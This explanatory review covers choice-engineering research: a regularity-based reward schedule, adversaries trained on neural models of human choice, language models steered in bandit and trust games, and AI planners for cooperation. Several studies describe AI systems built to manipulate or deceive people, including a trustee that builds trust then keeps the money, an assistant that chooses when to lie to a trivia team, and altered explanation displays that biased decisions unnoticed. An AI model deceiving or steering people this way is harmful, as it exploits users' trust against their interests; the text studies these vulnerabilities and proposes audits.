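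The result partly answers Dan and Loewenstein's question by showing that psychological intuition can at least compete with models at this task. RaCaS, a program built from a rule of thumb, beat every other entry in the competition. The team's better static schedule, also built from rules of thumb, produced a bias of about 64% and was not significantly worse than the static winner. But unlike the static entries, RaCaS could respond to what each participant did. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulation, that advantage alone added six points, the same as the gap between the team's static and dynamic entries.

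### What the bias cost participants

RaCaS participants found about 25.4 rewards on average, not significantly different from the 25 expected from choosing at random. This was one of the lowest averages in the competition. Within the RaCaS group, participants who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time averaged 28 rewards, and everyone else averaged 24.6. In the other entries, the same two groups averaged 30.6 and 28.6.

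Some of this pattern follows from the rules. Anyone who chooses the same side 100 times gets exactly 25 rewards, whatever the schedule, so strongly biased participants had to end up near that number. Only people who switch at the right times can do much better. Under RaCaS, the best time was often near the end, when the leftover rewards appeared on the other side and people who were still willing to explore could find them.

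The comparison also doesn't prove that bias caused the lower earnings. A participant who happened to find the late rewards would have had a reason to stay on the other side, which would have made their choices more balanced. The difference between 28 and 24.6 rewards is only 3.4 cents, so most participants had little reason to search harder.

People can be slow to return to an option that has improved, even when they can see it improving. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which the options changed over time. Among people who saw the results of both options, 52% of choices in the second period were for the better option when an option had improved, compared with 64% when one had deteriorated. Hiding the result of the unchosen option, as in the competition, widened the gap to 44% versus 67%.

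### Do people value regularity in itself?

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that people are attracted to regularity even when it brings no extra reward. They argue that models based only on learning from reward are therefore incomplete, and they report other results that seem inconsistent with such models. They accept that they can't rule out several other explanations.

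The simplest alternative explanation is that the target seemed to give rewards more often. On average, about three-quarters of the rewards RaCaS participants found were on the target side. Combined with the other averages, this gives roughly 27 rewards per 100 choices of the target and 21 per 100 choices of the other side. The difference was much larger at the start, when participants who kept choosing the target were rewarded half the time and the other side usually had no reward available.

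A learner that responds only to reward, and not to patterns, would also favour a target that is rewarded on every second choice, so the size of the RaCaS bias is not evidence that people like regularity. If the reinforcement learner from earlier, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 3, has had no rewards from the non-target side, the target's value moves between about 0.33 after a miss and 0.67 after a reward. The learner then chooses the target between 73% and 88% of the time. Dan and Loewenstein's simulated learner, which also responded only to reward, chose the target 70% of the time under the schedule designed for it.

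Early bad luck with an option can have a lasting effect, called the hot stove effect, because people stop sampling an option that seems worse and so never correct their impression of it. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested how strong this effect is when nobody manipulates the later results. Their participants drew balls from two bags with the same mix of colours. For the first 16 draws, the computer took 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, which led people to think that the mixes differed. One colour then became worth points, and 300 people made 84 draws of their own.

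People chose the bag that seemed better 57% of the time when a quarter of the draws paid, the same rate as in the competition, and 59% of the time when three-quarters paid. In both cases the preference had faded to about chance after a third of the draws. A false first impression is therefore unlikely to explain a bias that reached nearly 70% and kept growing. But Vanlooy and colleagues gave fair results after the first 16 draws, while RaCaS hid rewards throughout the session, so its participants had far less chance to correct their mistake.

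RaCaS also gives people a practical reason to stay with the target. Leaving interrupts the pattern, so a participant who leaves usually waits longer for the next reward. Staying is a sensible response for someone who notices the longer wait, because participants don't know that both sides have a fixed budget. Those who stay may miss rewards on the other side, but they haven't knowingly given up money for the sake of a pattern. To show that people value regularity in itself, an experiment would have to let them see how much money they give up for it.

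### Habit, control and risk

Repetition can create a preference too. In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) had people learn two separate pairs of options, then choose between options from different pairs. In one task, the better option in each pair gave a reward 70% of the time. People saw one pair 50 times and the other 30 times, with the results of both options shown on every trial. When the two better options then appeared together, 71% of the 49 participants chose the one from the pair they had seen more often.

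In the other tasks, too, people tended to prefer and overvalue the options they had chosen more often. RaCaS gets people to choose the target repeatedly by rewarding it well early on, and habit could then keep some of them choosing it. Its participants chose the target faster than the other side, and this difference was related to how biased they were. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues see the quick responses as a sign that regularity made people explore less, but habit would probably speed up responses too. Wagner and colleagues also found that people were more certain about the value of options they had chosen often, so repetition may work partly by making an option feel less risky.

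A sense of control might also matter. *The influence of action–outcome contingency on motivation from control* (Penton, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Karsh and Eitam in which people had to press four keys as randomly as they could. One key never had any effect, and the others made something happen on the screen 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. The effect earned no reward, but people pressed the more effective keys more often and more quickly. Penton and colleagues tested 56 people in a version where a white dot sometimes appeared without any key press, and found a similar influence on which keys they pressed.

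Control seems to affect people's choices even when they don't know what they are controlling. *How agency shapes behavior and performance* (Karsh, 2026) describes a later experiment in which a response produced an immediate flash only when a circle was a particular colour. Participants who could choose freely favoured the combinations that produced the flash, even if they weren't aware of the rule. Eitam, who had worked on this kind of motivation for years, joined the RaCaS team after the competition and helped connect its result to the theory.

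RaCaS may have given people a similar feeling of control, since a participant who had found the pattern could make a reward appear by clicking the right number of times, but nobody asked participants whether they felt in control. *The intrinsic value of choice* reports that people will give up some reward to make their own choices, and *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* reports that they like having a choice even when it doesn't raise their expected reward. But RaCaS participants were free to choose on every trial, so a liking for choice could favour the target only if choosing it felt more like being in control.

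Participants who dislike uncertainty could also have preferred the target because they knew when it would pay. This explanation is hard to distinguish from a preference for regularity, because a regular option is less uncertain almost by definition. Unlike a preference for regularity, though, it predicts that people who enjoy risk will be less attracted to RaCaS's pattern.

Regular rewards aren't always more attractive than irregular ones. In *Feeding behaviour, risk-sensitivity and response control*, mice chose between a reward after a fixed delay and one after a variable delay. Of the 44 mice, 34 developed a strong preference for the variable delay, and the other ten had a weaker preference for it. *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders* suggests this may be because a reward loses value quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. In its example,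 a reward is worth 100 immediately, 30 after a delay of 25 units and 15 after a delay of 50. An option that delivers the reward immediately half the time and after 50 units the other half is then worth 57.5 on average, compared with 30 for one that always delivers it after 25. Mice waiting for food are in a very different situation from people clicking for cents, but an explanation based on a general preference for regularity would have to account for why the mice preferred the variable delay.

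When people switch away from the target could help show whether they are following the pattern. If every fifth choice of the target is rewarded, the simulated learner above has its lowest estimate of the target's value after four misses in a row. It then chooses the target only about 52% of the time, compared with about 82% just after a reward. A person who has worked out the pattern should be least likely to switch after those four misses, because the next reward is due.

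Even that would show only that people use the pattern to predict rewards. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues propose comparing algorithms that differ in how regular their rewards are, and asking participants how much control they feel and whether they can reproduce the pattern. Both competition versions used the regular pattern, so their results can't show how much of the bias it produced. The most informative comparison would be with a copy of RaCaS that gave rewards equally often and hid the other side's rewards equally well, but spaced the target's rewards irregularly.

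## Adversaries trained on a model of human players

The RaCaS team used their own insight to decide when to place rewards. A program can instead search for a good schedule by training on a model of a person. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a *learner model*, a neural network trained on records of people's choices to predict a participant's next choice. Programs called *trained adversaries* learned to push the learner model's choices toward a target, then steered new people in three tasks.

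### Building the adversary

The method has four steps:

1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and train a network to predict each person's next choice from what they have done and seen so far.
2. Freeze the network, so that its predictions follow the same rule from then on.
3. Let the adversary set the rewards, or whatever else it controls, while the network plays the part of the person. The adversary scores points when the network does what the researchers want, and over many simulated sessions it learns which moves bring the most points. It also has to keep to a budget, such as a fixed number of rewards for each option.
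4. Run the adversary on new people, while the frozen network keeps track of each person's history.

Dezfouli and colleagues used a network in step 3 because training the adversary on people would have taken far too long. For the bandit task alone, they tried 18 combinations of training settings, ran each for up to 900,000 training steps, and compared the resulting adversaries over 2,000 simulated sessions each.

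The learner model is a *recurrent* network, which carries an internal state from one trial to the next. In these experiments the state consisted of only 3 to 10 numbers. After each trial, the network updates it using the person's last choice, the result and anything new on the screen. A softmax rule then turns the state into a probability for each possible choice. In training, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the choice the person actually made. A probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, and a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61.

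The researchers don't have to decide in advance how people learn, as they would with EWA or Q-learning (the value update from the first section). An earlier study, *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019), shows why this can help. In it, 101 people pressed two buttons to win chocolates or crackers. About a third had depression, a third had bipolar disorder and a third had neither. Except in the bipolar group, people were *less* likely to repeat a choice just after it was rewarded. Standard Q-learning can't reproduce this with any parameter values, because a reward always raises the value of the chosen action. The recurrent network reproduced it without being designed to, and it predicted the choices of people it wasn't trained on better than three versions of Q-learning and a logistic regression. An adversary that relied on standard Q-learning would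 have been wrong about how a reward affected the next choice of people in the other two groups.

In step 4, the network receives the person's real choices instead of making its own, and updates its state. The adversary uses that state to decide what the person will see next. Neither program's rule changes during the session. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, described the machine in its announcement of the study as gaining insights from participants' responses and then targeting their weaknesses. Those insights came from earlier participants, and the people who faced the adversary supplied only their own histories.

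### Closed-loop and open-loop adversaries

An adversary that responds to the person in this way is *closed-loop*. An *open-loop* adversary never receives the person's choices or the network's state. It still trains on the learner model, but it can learn only what works on people in general at each point in the session. The dynamic and static tracks of the Choice Engineering Competition differ in much the same way.

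Dezfouli and colleagues used closed-loop adversaries for the bandit task and the trust game, and an open-loop adversary for a test of self-control. They didn't test both kinds on people in the same task, so the experiments can't show how much an adversary gains from feedback.

### Choosing between two equal options

The bandit task came from the competition, with the same 100 choices and 25 rewards for each option. The software prevents the adversary from assigning an option more than 25 rewards. If the adversary has assigned an option only 20 by trial 95, the software assigns it a reward on each of the last five trials.

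Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 simulated Q-learners. They trained a learner model on the simulated choices and an adversary on the learner model. The adversary got the Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time. Dan and Loewenstein had reached 70% in a similar simulation, but they gave their program the correct formula for how the simulated learners chose, while Dezfouli and colleagues used only a record of choices.

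For the experiment with people, they trained the learner model on 484 participants whose choices Dan and Loewenstein had published. They then recruited 157 new people the same way the competition had, for the same pay. These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the learner model in simulation. The natural baseline is 50%, since both options have the same number of rewards. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports this baseline, reporting that the 484 earlier participants had no significant preference for either option.

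The result is almost identical to the 69.8% that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues obtained with RaCaS. The two experiments recruited people separately, so a small difference between the methods could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the trained adversary produced about the same bias, although nobody designed it around a regular pattern. A bias of this size is therefore less likely to require a preference for regular patterns, though the adversary's rewards may have looked regular to some participants.

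To find out how the adversary worked, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the learner model and looked at where it put the rewards. It began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the learner was choosing the target reliably, the adversary put rewards on the other option, where the learner was unlikely to find them. It rewarded the target only occasionally, which hardly changed the learner's choices and saved rewards for later. If the learner tried the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring the learner back.

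The timing of rewards strongly affects how many a person finds. Suppose someone chooses the non-target option in 30% of trials. If that option's 25 rewards fall at random, the person finds 7 or 8 of them. If they all fall on trials when the chance of a non-target choice is only 10%, the person finds 2 or 3, and the option seems much less rewarding than it is.

In another simulation, the learner tended to return to the target right after trying the other option and getting no reward. The adversary assigned a reward to the non-target option on the next trial, when the learner had usually gone back to the target. A static schedule can't do this, because it is set before anyone knows when a particular person will try the other option.

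The adversary trained on Q-learners timed its rewards differently. It put no rewards on the non-target option in the first half, so a few target rewards were enough to keep the learner choosing the target 70 to 80% of the time. It placed the non-target rewards toward the end and offset them with more frequent target rewards. In simulation, each adversary did much worse against the kind of learner it hadn't trained on.

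### Errors in a go/no-go task

In the second task, people saw a series of 350 shapes. They had to press the space bar for a "go" shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a "no-go" shape, such as a blue triangle. Go shapes appeared in 90% of trials. (One sentence in the article gives 90% as the share of no-go trials, but the task description shows that this is a mistake.) The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and its goal was to cause as many errors as possible.

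The learner model was trained on data from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. On average, people made 9.5 errors with a random order, and 139 new participants made 11.7 when the adversary set the order. Errors rose by about a quarter but remained rare, going from 2.7% of trials to 3.3%.

The adversary spread the no-go trials over the whole session but put more of them toward the end, because people in the random condition had become worse at holding back as time went on. It couldn't leave them all to the end, since a cluster of triangles would have made people more cautious.

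This task tests attention much more than learning from results. People already know the right response to each shape, and they have no payoffs to compare. A long run of circles may teach them to press automatically, but the adversary succeeds mainly by putting the difficult trials where concentration is weakest. The open-loop design fits this explanation. The adversary's only inputs were the trial number and how many shapes of each type it had already shown, so it relied on a decline in performance that most people shared rather than on any one person's history.

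In both conditions, the analysis included only people who made fewer than 32 errors. There were about 35 no-go trials, so this limit excluded anyone who pressed the bar for every shape. It removes people who weren't trying, but it would also remove anyone the adversary pushed to 32 or more errors, which could make the adversary's effect look smaller. Dezfouli and colleagues collected the adversarial data after the random data, so differences between the two groups of people could account for some of the gap.

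### A trustee that builds trust and then keeps the money

The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor received 20 units and decided how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose what share to return. People played the investor and earned a cent for each unit. The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

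The learner model was based on the choices of 232 people who played with a trustee that set its repayments at random. (The article calls the trustee a random investor, but the people were the investors.) People generally invested more after the trustee returned a larger share. A trustee can therefore raise later investments by repaying more now, though this reduces its current earnings.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries on this model. One was rewarded for the units it kept in each round, and 209 people played against it. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If an early investment was very small, it returned up to 75%. For example, someone who invested 4 units would get back 9 of the resulting 12 and finish the round with 25. The adversary would keep only 3 units, but the investor would have a good reason to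 send more next time. The borrower in the first section's lending game similarly repays early loans and defaults on the last.

According to Zhang and colleagues, who used the same data, this trustee earned an average of 273 units from people. In Dezfouli and colleagues' simulations, it earned roughly 260 to 300, depending on the training settings. Each unit invested is tripled, which adds two units to the total the players share. If the trustee took 273, the investors would end up with more than the 200 units they could have kept only if they invested more than about 137 in total, or nearly 14 a round.

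The adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee. But the random trustee gave back half of what it received on average, so any stingier trustee might have earned more, even without steering. A better comparison would be a trustee that never repaid anything, which Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test on people. The adversary could have played that way, but its training led it to repay early, so early repayment probably earned more against the learner model than never repaying.

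The other adversary played 155 people and scored only at the end, when it lost a point for each unit of difference between the two players' total earnings. These are the repayments that would make a single round equal:

| Investment | Trustee receives | Equalising repayment | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Below 5 units, the investor stays ahead even if the trustee returns nothing, so the fairness-seeking adversary needed larger investments to equalize earnings. It therefore also began with high repayments to small investors, and later made its repayments more proportional to the investments. People invested more over the rounds, and the gap in earnings was smaller than with either of the other trustees. The adversary aimed only for equal earnings, but the table shows that equality at high investment also leaves both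 players with more. Both adversaries won people's trust in the first few rounds, and people could tell them apart only by their later repayments.

### The same method against language models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the bandit and trust experiments with four language models in place of people. All four are now old, but the comparison shows which habits make a player easy to steer. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate learner model and adversary for each one. The table gives the share of target choices in the bandit task:

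| Player | Ordinary play | With its adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 tended to settle on an option soon after it gave a reward and to keep choosing it through long runs without one. Their adversaries only had to steer the first few choices to the target option, and could then schedule the non-target rewards at almost any point. People switched far more often after an unrewarded choice, so their adversary had to keep drawing them back to the target.

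In the trust game, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did better than people. They invested so little, whatever the trustee did, that the profit-seeking adversary earned less than they did. Gemini 1.5 also finished slightly ahead, with 224 units to the adversary's 205. GPT-3.5, the hardest of the four to steer in the bandit task, lost the most, and its adversary earned 377. A player that is easy to steer in one task can therefore be hard to exploit in another. GPT-4 tended not to change its behaviour, which helped the adversary in the bandit task but protected GPT-4 in the trust game.

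### Misleading a team in person

A later study, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), used a similar method with students in a room instead of paid online workers. Twenty-five teams of three answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, everyone saw the others' answers and the assistant's, then divided influence points among the three team members and the assistant. The team scored the points given to whoever was right, so it did best by learning whom to trust.

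For the first ten rounds the assistant gave honest answers with 75% accuracy. For the other 15 it tried to lower the team's score, deciding in each round whether to lie. When it lied, it backed the answer of the most accurate team member who had got the question wrong. A lie could lower the team's score in that round, but it also reduced the weight that people would give the assistant later. To balance the two, the assistant needed a model of how trust changes.

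Musaffar and colleagues compared two such models. One came from earlier research on trust in robots and treats trust as a running estimate of reliability. If successes and failures count equally, expected trust after s correct and f wrong answers is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

With eight right and two wrong, trust is 0.75, and three lies in a row reduce it to 0.6. The full model gives successes and failures different weights, and scales the result so that each person's trust adds up to 1. The other model was a small neural network trained on the teams' data to predict how people hand out points, based on their results over the last five rounds.

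The network predicted people's allocations better, and the attack based on it did more harm. Scores fell significantly in the 13 teams that faced the assistant using the network. Scores in the other 12 teams fell less, and that fall could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant.

The teams gave the assistant's answers fewer points as the rounds went by, and this was clearest in the teams it harmed most, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late to prevent the damage. The researchers compared each team's later scores with its own earlier ones, so tiredness or harder questions could explain part of the fall. Any assistant that often gives wrong answers will also lower scores, regardless of when it gives them. The difference between the two attacks is better evidence that the model of trust mattered, though it comes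 from only 25 teams.

### Predictions beyond the training data

An adversary is useful because it creates unusual situations, but a learner model is least reliable in situations that are rare in its training data. If both options in the bandit task paid at random a quarter of the time, only about one person in 1,000 would get five rewards from their first five choices. A model trained on a few hundred such people would have almost no examples of how people react to this many early rewards, but the adversary opens with a run of rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues call the model's unreliability in rare situations *extrapolation error*, a term from research on reinforcement learning with recorded data. An adversary can make the problem worse, because its training favours any schedule that works on the model, including one that works only because the model mispredicts people.

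The error seems to have been modest in these tasks. In the bandit experiment, the bias was 26 points above the baseline in simulation and 20 points with people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the participants in the two experiments may have differed. They kept the networks small to limit the problem. A more thorough remedy would add the new participants' data to the training set, retrain both programs and repeat until people behave as intended. They expect this process to converge in many cases but haven't shown that it does.

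A model that accurately predicts the next choice isn't necessarily a good one to practise on, because in step 3 it has to make a whole session of choices on its own. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts people will repeat their last choice. If someone switches in 10% of trials, the model is right 90% of the time. But it doesn't use rewards, so an adversary that practised on it would find that no schedule had any effect.

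They found a similar weakness in Centaur, a large language model that other researchers had trained further on human choices from 160 experiments. In one test, the better of two options paid 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and after 50 trials these odds swapped. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did, the language model it was built from. But when the models made their own choices, Llama adapted to the swap more like the simulated learner, while some runs of Centaur kept choosing the originally better option to the end. In another task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but didn't show this effect when it played by itself.

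A small network can do better on this kind of test. When the network from the 2019 study played the button task by itself, it favoured the better button and was less likely to repeat a choice just after a reward, like the people it had learned from. The problem is also less severe when an adversary faces a person, because the network receives the person's real choices on every trial and its mistakes don't build up in the same way. However, an adversary that has learned a bad plan will still carry it out.

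### Conditions that favoured the adversary

Like RaCaS, the adversary in the bandit task controlled everything people learned about the two options, and participants had just as little money at stake. All three experiments used people who do short tasks online for small payments, and the longest had 350 trials, so they can't show whether the bias would last for weeks or among people with more at stake. The equal budgets, however, made the adversary's task harder. A company that could reward one option as often as it liked wouldn't need to hide rewards on the other.

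In CSIRO's announcement, Dezfouli described the research as theoretical and its implications as "potentially quite staggering". The experiments show that a program can find an effective schedule from records of ordinary behaviour. Dezfouli and colleagues report no test of what participants noticed, so we can't conclude that people were unaware of the schedule. Some people in the trust game must have seen that the repayments had dried up, and may have kept investing in the hope that repayments would recover.

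Li and Yin partly tested awareness in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants judged 15 cases, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, using an AI recommendation and a display of how much each fact had counted toward it. Li and Yin trained a network on 272 people's decisions in four such tasks, then used it to alter the displays, but not the recommendations, so that new participants would treat one group less favourably than another.

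Decisions became significantly more unfair on at least one of two measures in three of the tasks. Participants rated the altered displays about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as other people rated the genuine ones. When Li and Yin used the same method to steer people toward more accurate decisions, accuracy improved in three tasks, and again the ratings hardly changed.

Similar ratings are weaker evidence than answers to a direct question about tampering would be. Each participant saw only one kind of display, so none could compare a manipulated display with a genuine one. The study also concerns influence on separate judgements, not learning over repeated choices. An adversary that works through rewards may be harder to detect, because a single missing reward looks like bad luck, or easier, because people have many trials to spot a pattern in.

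### Predicting who is easy to steer

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes a way to identify susceptible people in advance and to detect steering from records of behaviour. The claims are hard to assess because the two abstracts summarising the work leave out much of the method.

They replaced the usual learner model with an even smaller recurrent network, whose state has only four numbers, and looked for its *fixed points*. If the network is given the same event over and over, such as "chose the first option, no reward", its preference moves a little each time until it settles at the fixed point for that event.

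In the bandit task, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice of one option moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under an adversary. If these figures are the log-odds of choosing that option again, then after a long series of misses a person would have a 44% chance of choosing it again in ordinary play and a 75% chance under the adversary. This fits the tactic of rewarding the target only occasionally, which teaches people that a reward may still come after several misses. George and colleagues write in one abstract that adversaries reshape the "entire attractor landscape", but in the other they report that the fixed points for rewarded choices in the bandit task didn't change significantly. The second, narrower claim fits the reported numbers better.

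The go/no-go result is harder to believe. The fixed point for no-go trials moved from −2.81 to +1.32. If these are the log-odds of pressing the key, the probability of a mistake rises from 6% to 79%. In the 2020 experiment, people who faced the adversary averaged 11.7 errors across all trials, so they erred on at most a third of the no-go trials. A fixed point describes what would happen if no-go trials went on indefinitely, but they were rare in the experiment, so the network may again be extrapolating far beyond its data.

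George and colleagues also report that a person's baseline fixed points predict how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60, which would account for 36% of the variation in susceptibility between people. They classify 36% of people (the same figure by coincidence) as resistant, and say these people were close to indifferent at baseline.

The correlation could be partly an artefact. Its slope, −0.86 logits per logit, suggests that susceptibility means the change from a person's baseline to their later score. Chance variation alone tends to make such a change correlate negatively with the baseline, because someone with an unusually low first score will probably score higher the second time. If the two scores were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be −0.71 and the slope −1. The abstracts mention no correction for this. A convincing test would measure people in ordinary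 play, predict how far each would shift, and only then introduce the adversary. The 2020 experiments couldn't do this because different people took part in the ordinary and adversarial sessions.

The proposed audit uses the same measurement. An auditor would fit the small network to each user's record of choices and rewards, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose values had drifted outside the normal range. The abstracts describe this as deployable but give no detection or false-alarm rates. If the normal range covered 95% of unsteered users, the audit would wrongly flag 50 in every 1,000 of them. People's responses to a missing reward could also change because the service had changed or they had grown used to it. The auditor would also need records from unsteered users to establish the normal range.

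## AI planners that raise cooperation in human groups

Except for the trustee that aimed for equal earnings, the trained adversaries worked against people or pushed them toward a target that didn't benefit them. Researchers can also use the same method to help a group. A *social planner* is an agent that sets allocations or connections in a group to improve a shared outcome, such as total earnings. Planners can help most in social dilemmas, where each person gains by holding back but everyone is worse off if they all do.

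Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested AI planners on people in three games. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to share out a common resource (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*). McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained one to recommend who should connect with whom (*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*). Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained one to win people's votes (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*).

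### Practising on imitations of people

All three studies use roughly the same method as the trained adversaries, but with groups. The planner practises on *virtual players*, which imitate people the researchers recorded, mostly under simple hand-written rules. It scores points based on the group outcome, and the researchers then test it on new people.

In the common-pool study, each virtual player is a recurrent network that predicts how much of an offer a person will return. It receives nine numbers each round: the current offers to all four players, what each returned in the previous round, and the size of the pool. Koster and colleagues trained these networks on 537 games.

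Koster and colleagues also tested the networks in simulations of whole games, where Centaur had sometimes failed. They kept four versions that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little under a rule that divided the pool at random.

McKee and colleagues used a simpler imitation of human players. They fitted a short formula to people's choices. It gives the probability that a virtual player cooperates, based on how many neighbours the player has, how many of those cooperate, and the player's own disposition.

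A new planner, like the adversaries, creates situations that are rare in the recorded data. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, call this a paradox, because a good model of people requires data collected under the rule that the model is meant to help design. In the common-pool game, however, the earnings and inequality of real groups fell almost entirely within the range that simulations with virtual players had predicted, even for a rule that was not in the training data.

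### A common pool that players can use up

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, the planner or a fixed rule offers each player part of the pool. Players choose how much of their offer to return and keep the rest as earnings. Whatever they return grows by 40% and goes back into the pool. The pool can't hold more than 200 units and can't recover once it reaches zero. The game lasts 40 rounds, but players don't know this, and their bonus depends on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round.

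Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three rules that differ only in a weight w:

offer = w × (pool / 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (player's last return / everyone's last returns)

The *equal* rule sets w to 1, the *mixed* rule to 0.5 and the *proportional* rule to 0. Under all three, everyone gets 50 units in round one. Suppose Ann and Ben each return 40, Cal returns 30 and Dee returns nothing. The 110 returned units grow to 154, and the next offers are:

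| | Returned | Kept | Equal | Mixed | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 10 | 38.5 | 47.25 | 56 |
| Ben | 40 | 10 | 38.5 | 47.25 | 56 |
| Cal | 30 | 20 | 38.5 | 40.25 | 42 |
| Dee | 0 | 50 | 38.5 | 19.25 | 0 |

Under the equal rule, a player who returns one more unit adds 1.4 units to the pool but gets only 0.35 of them in the next round, so players do better by returning nothing, as Dee did. Under the proportional rule, the player gets back all 1.4 units, as long as the pool isn't full. But Dee now has nothing to return, so every later offer to her will also be zero. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap.

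The group can sustain a full pool indefinitely if everyone keeps no more than 29% of each offer, or about 14 units out of 50.

In Experiment 1, 640 people played in groups of four, with 40 groups under each rule and 40 under the planner. Inequality in the table is the Gini coefficient of players' total earnings, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and rises as earnings become more unequal.

| | Games that lasted 40 rounds | All four players still active | Inequality |
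|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Planner | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

(The article gives the last 55% as a share of the games that lasted. That would be 14.3 games out of 26, so it more likely means 22 of all 40 games.)

Total earnings were about 150% higher under the planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. Inequality was lowest under the equal and mixed rules only because most of those groups ran out of resources and everyone earned little. Games under the planner didn't last significantly longer than games under the proportional rule, but more people were still taking part under the planner.

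### Short exclusions and generous offers

The planner shared the pool more equally when it was nearly full, but when the pool was low it favoured the players who returned the most. Koster and colleagues confirmed this in simulation by giving the planner false information about the size of the pool.

It also excluded people often, but briefly. Someone who returned little typically received nothing for one to five rounds and then got a generous offer. Koster and colleagues suggest that these offers encouraged people to return more. Their evidence is that the size of an offer was most closely related to what the player returned in that same round, which is fairly weak evidence because people can only return what they have received.

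Koster and colleagues then looked for a simple formula that would behave in the same way. They kept the equation for the three fixed rules but let the weight on equal sharing depend on the pool:

w = (pool / 200)²²

They chose the exponent 22 because it gave virtual players the highest earnings. With an exponent this high, the rule is close to proportional unless the pool is almost full:

| Pool | Part shared equally | Offer to someone who returned nothing |
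|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 154 | 0.3% | 0.1 |

In the example above, the pool has fallen to 154, so Dee gets almost nothing in round two. If the other three return 80% of what they receive, the pool grows to about 172 and then 191, and Dee's offers rise to about 2 units and then 18, which is enough for her to take part again. In the simulations, rules that shared equally at lower pool sizes did worse, because they readmitted people with offers too small to matter.

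Dee can still earn more by keeping everything, which gives her about 70 units in these four rounds, than by keeping 29% of a full pool's offer each time, which would give her about 56. Free-riding is less attractive under the simple rule than under equal sharing, but it can still earn a player more if the others are willing to rebuild the pool.

### A rule that players preferred to the planner

In Experiment 2, Koster and colleagues compared 40 new groups under the simple rule with 40 under the planner and 40 under the proportional rule. Groups earned more under the simple rule and the planner than under the proportional rule, and earnings under the first two did not differ significantly. Earnings were more equal under the simple rule than under either of the others. A planner retrained on more data later produced slightly higher earnings than the simple rule, but again with greater inequality.

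Players also rated the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the planner, and were more willing to play under it again. Each group had experienced only one of the two, so no player compared them directly.

The instructions may explain part of the difference. People under the simple rule read that the "manager" would give to everyone when the pool was large and, when it was small, would favour those who had returned most. People under the planner read only that the manager aimed to make all players as much money as possible. A fairer test of the rules would give both groups equally useful explanations, though it would be hard to write one for a neural network.

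Experiment 4 tested whether the planner would keep its advantage as people got used to it. Eighty groups played three games in a row, half with the retrained planner and half with the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The instructions for the proportional rule explained that everyone could keep 29% indefinitely.

Groups with the planner earned more in all three games. Their earnings rose between the first game and the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell. The planner's lead over that rule therefore grew, whereas it should have shrunk if people had been learning to take advantage of the planner. However, the experiment covered only one session and didn't include the simple rule, so it can't show whether the planner would have done as well as this simplified version of itself.

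### Recommending links between people

In McKee and colleagues' experiment, 16 people played on a network for 15 rounds, choosing each time whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. Someone with four neighbours would therefore pay 0.20 to give them 0.40 in total, and could always earn more in that round by defecting. The AI planner did not give players money or take it away.

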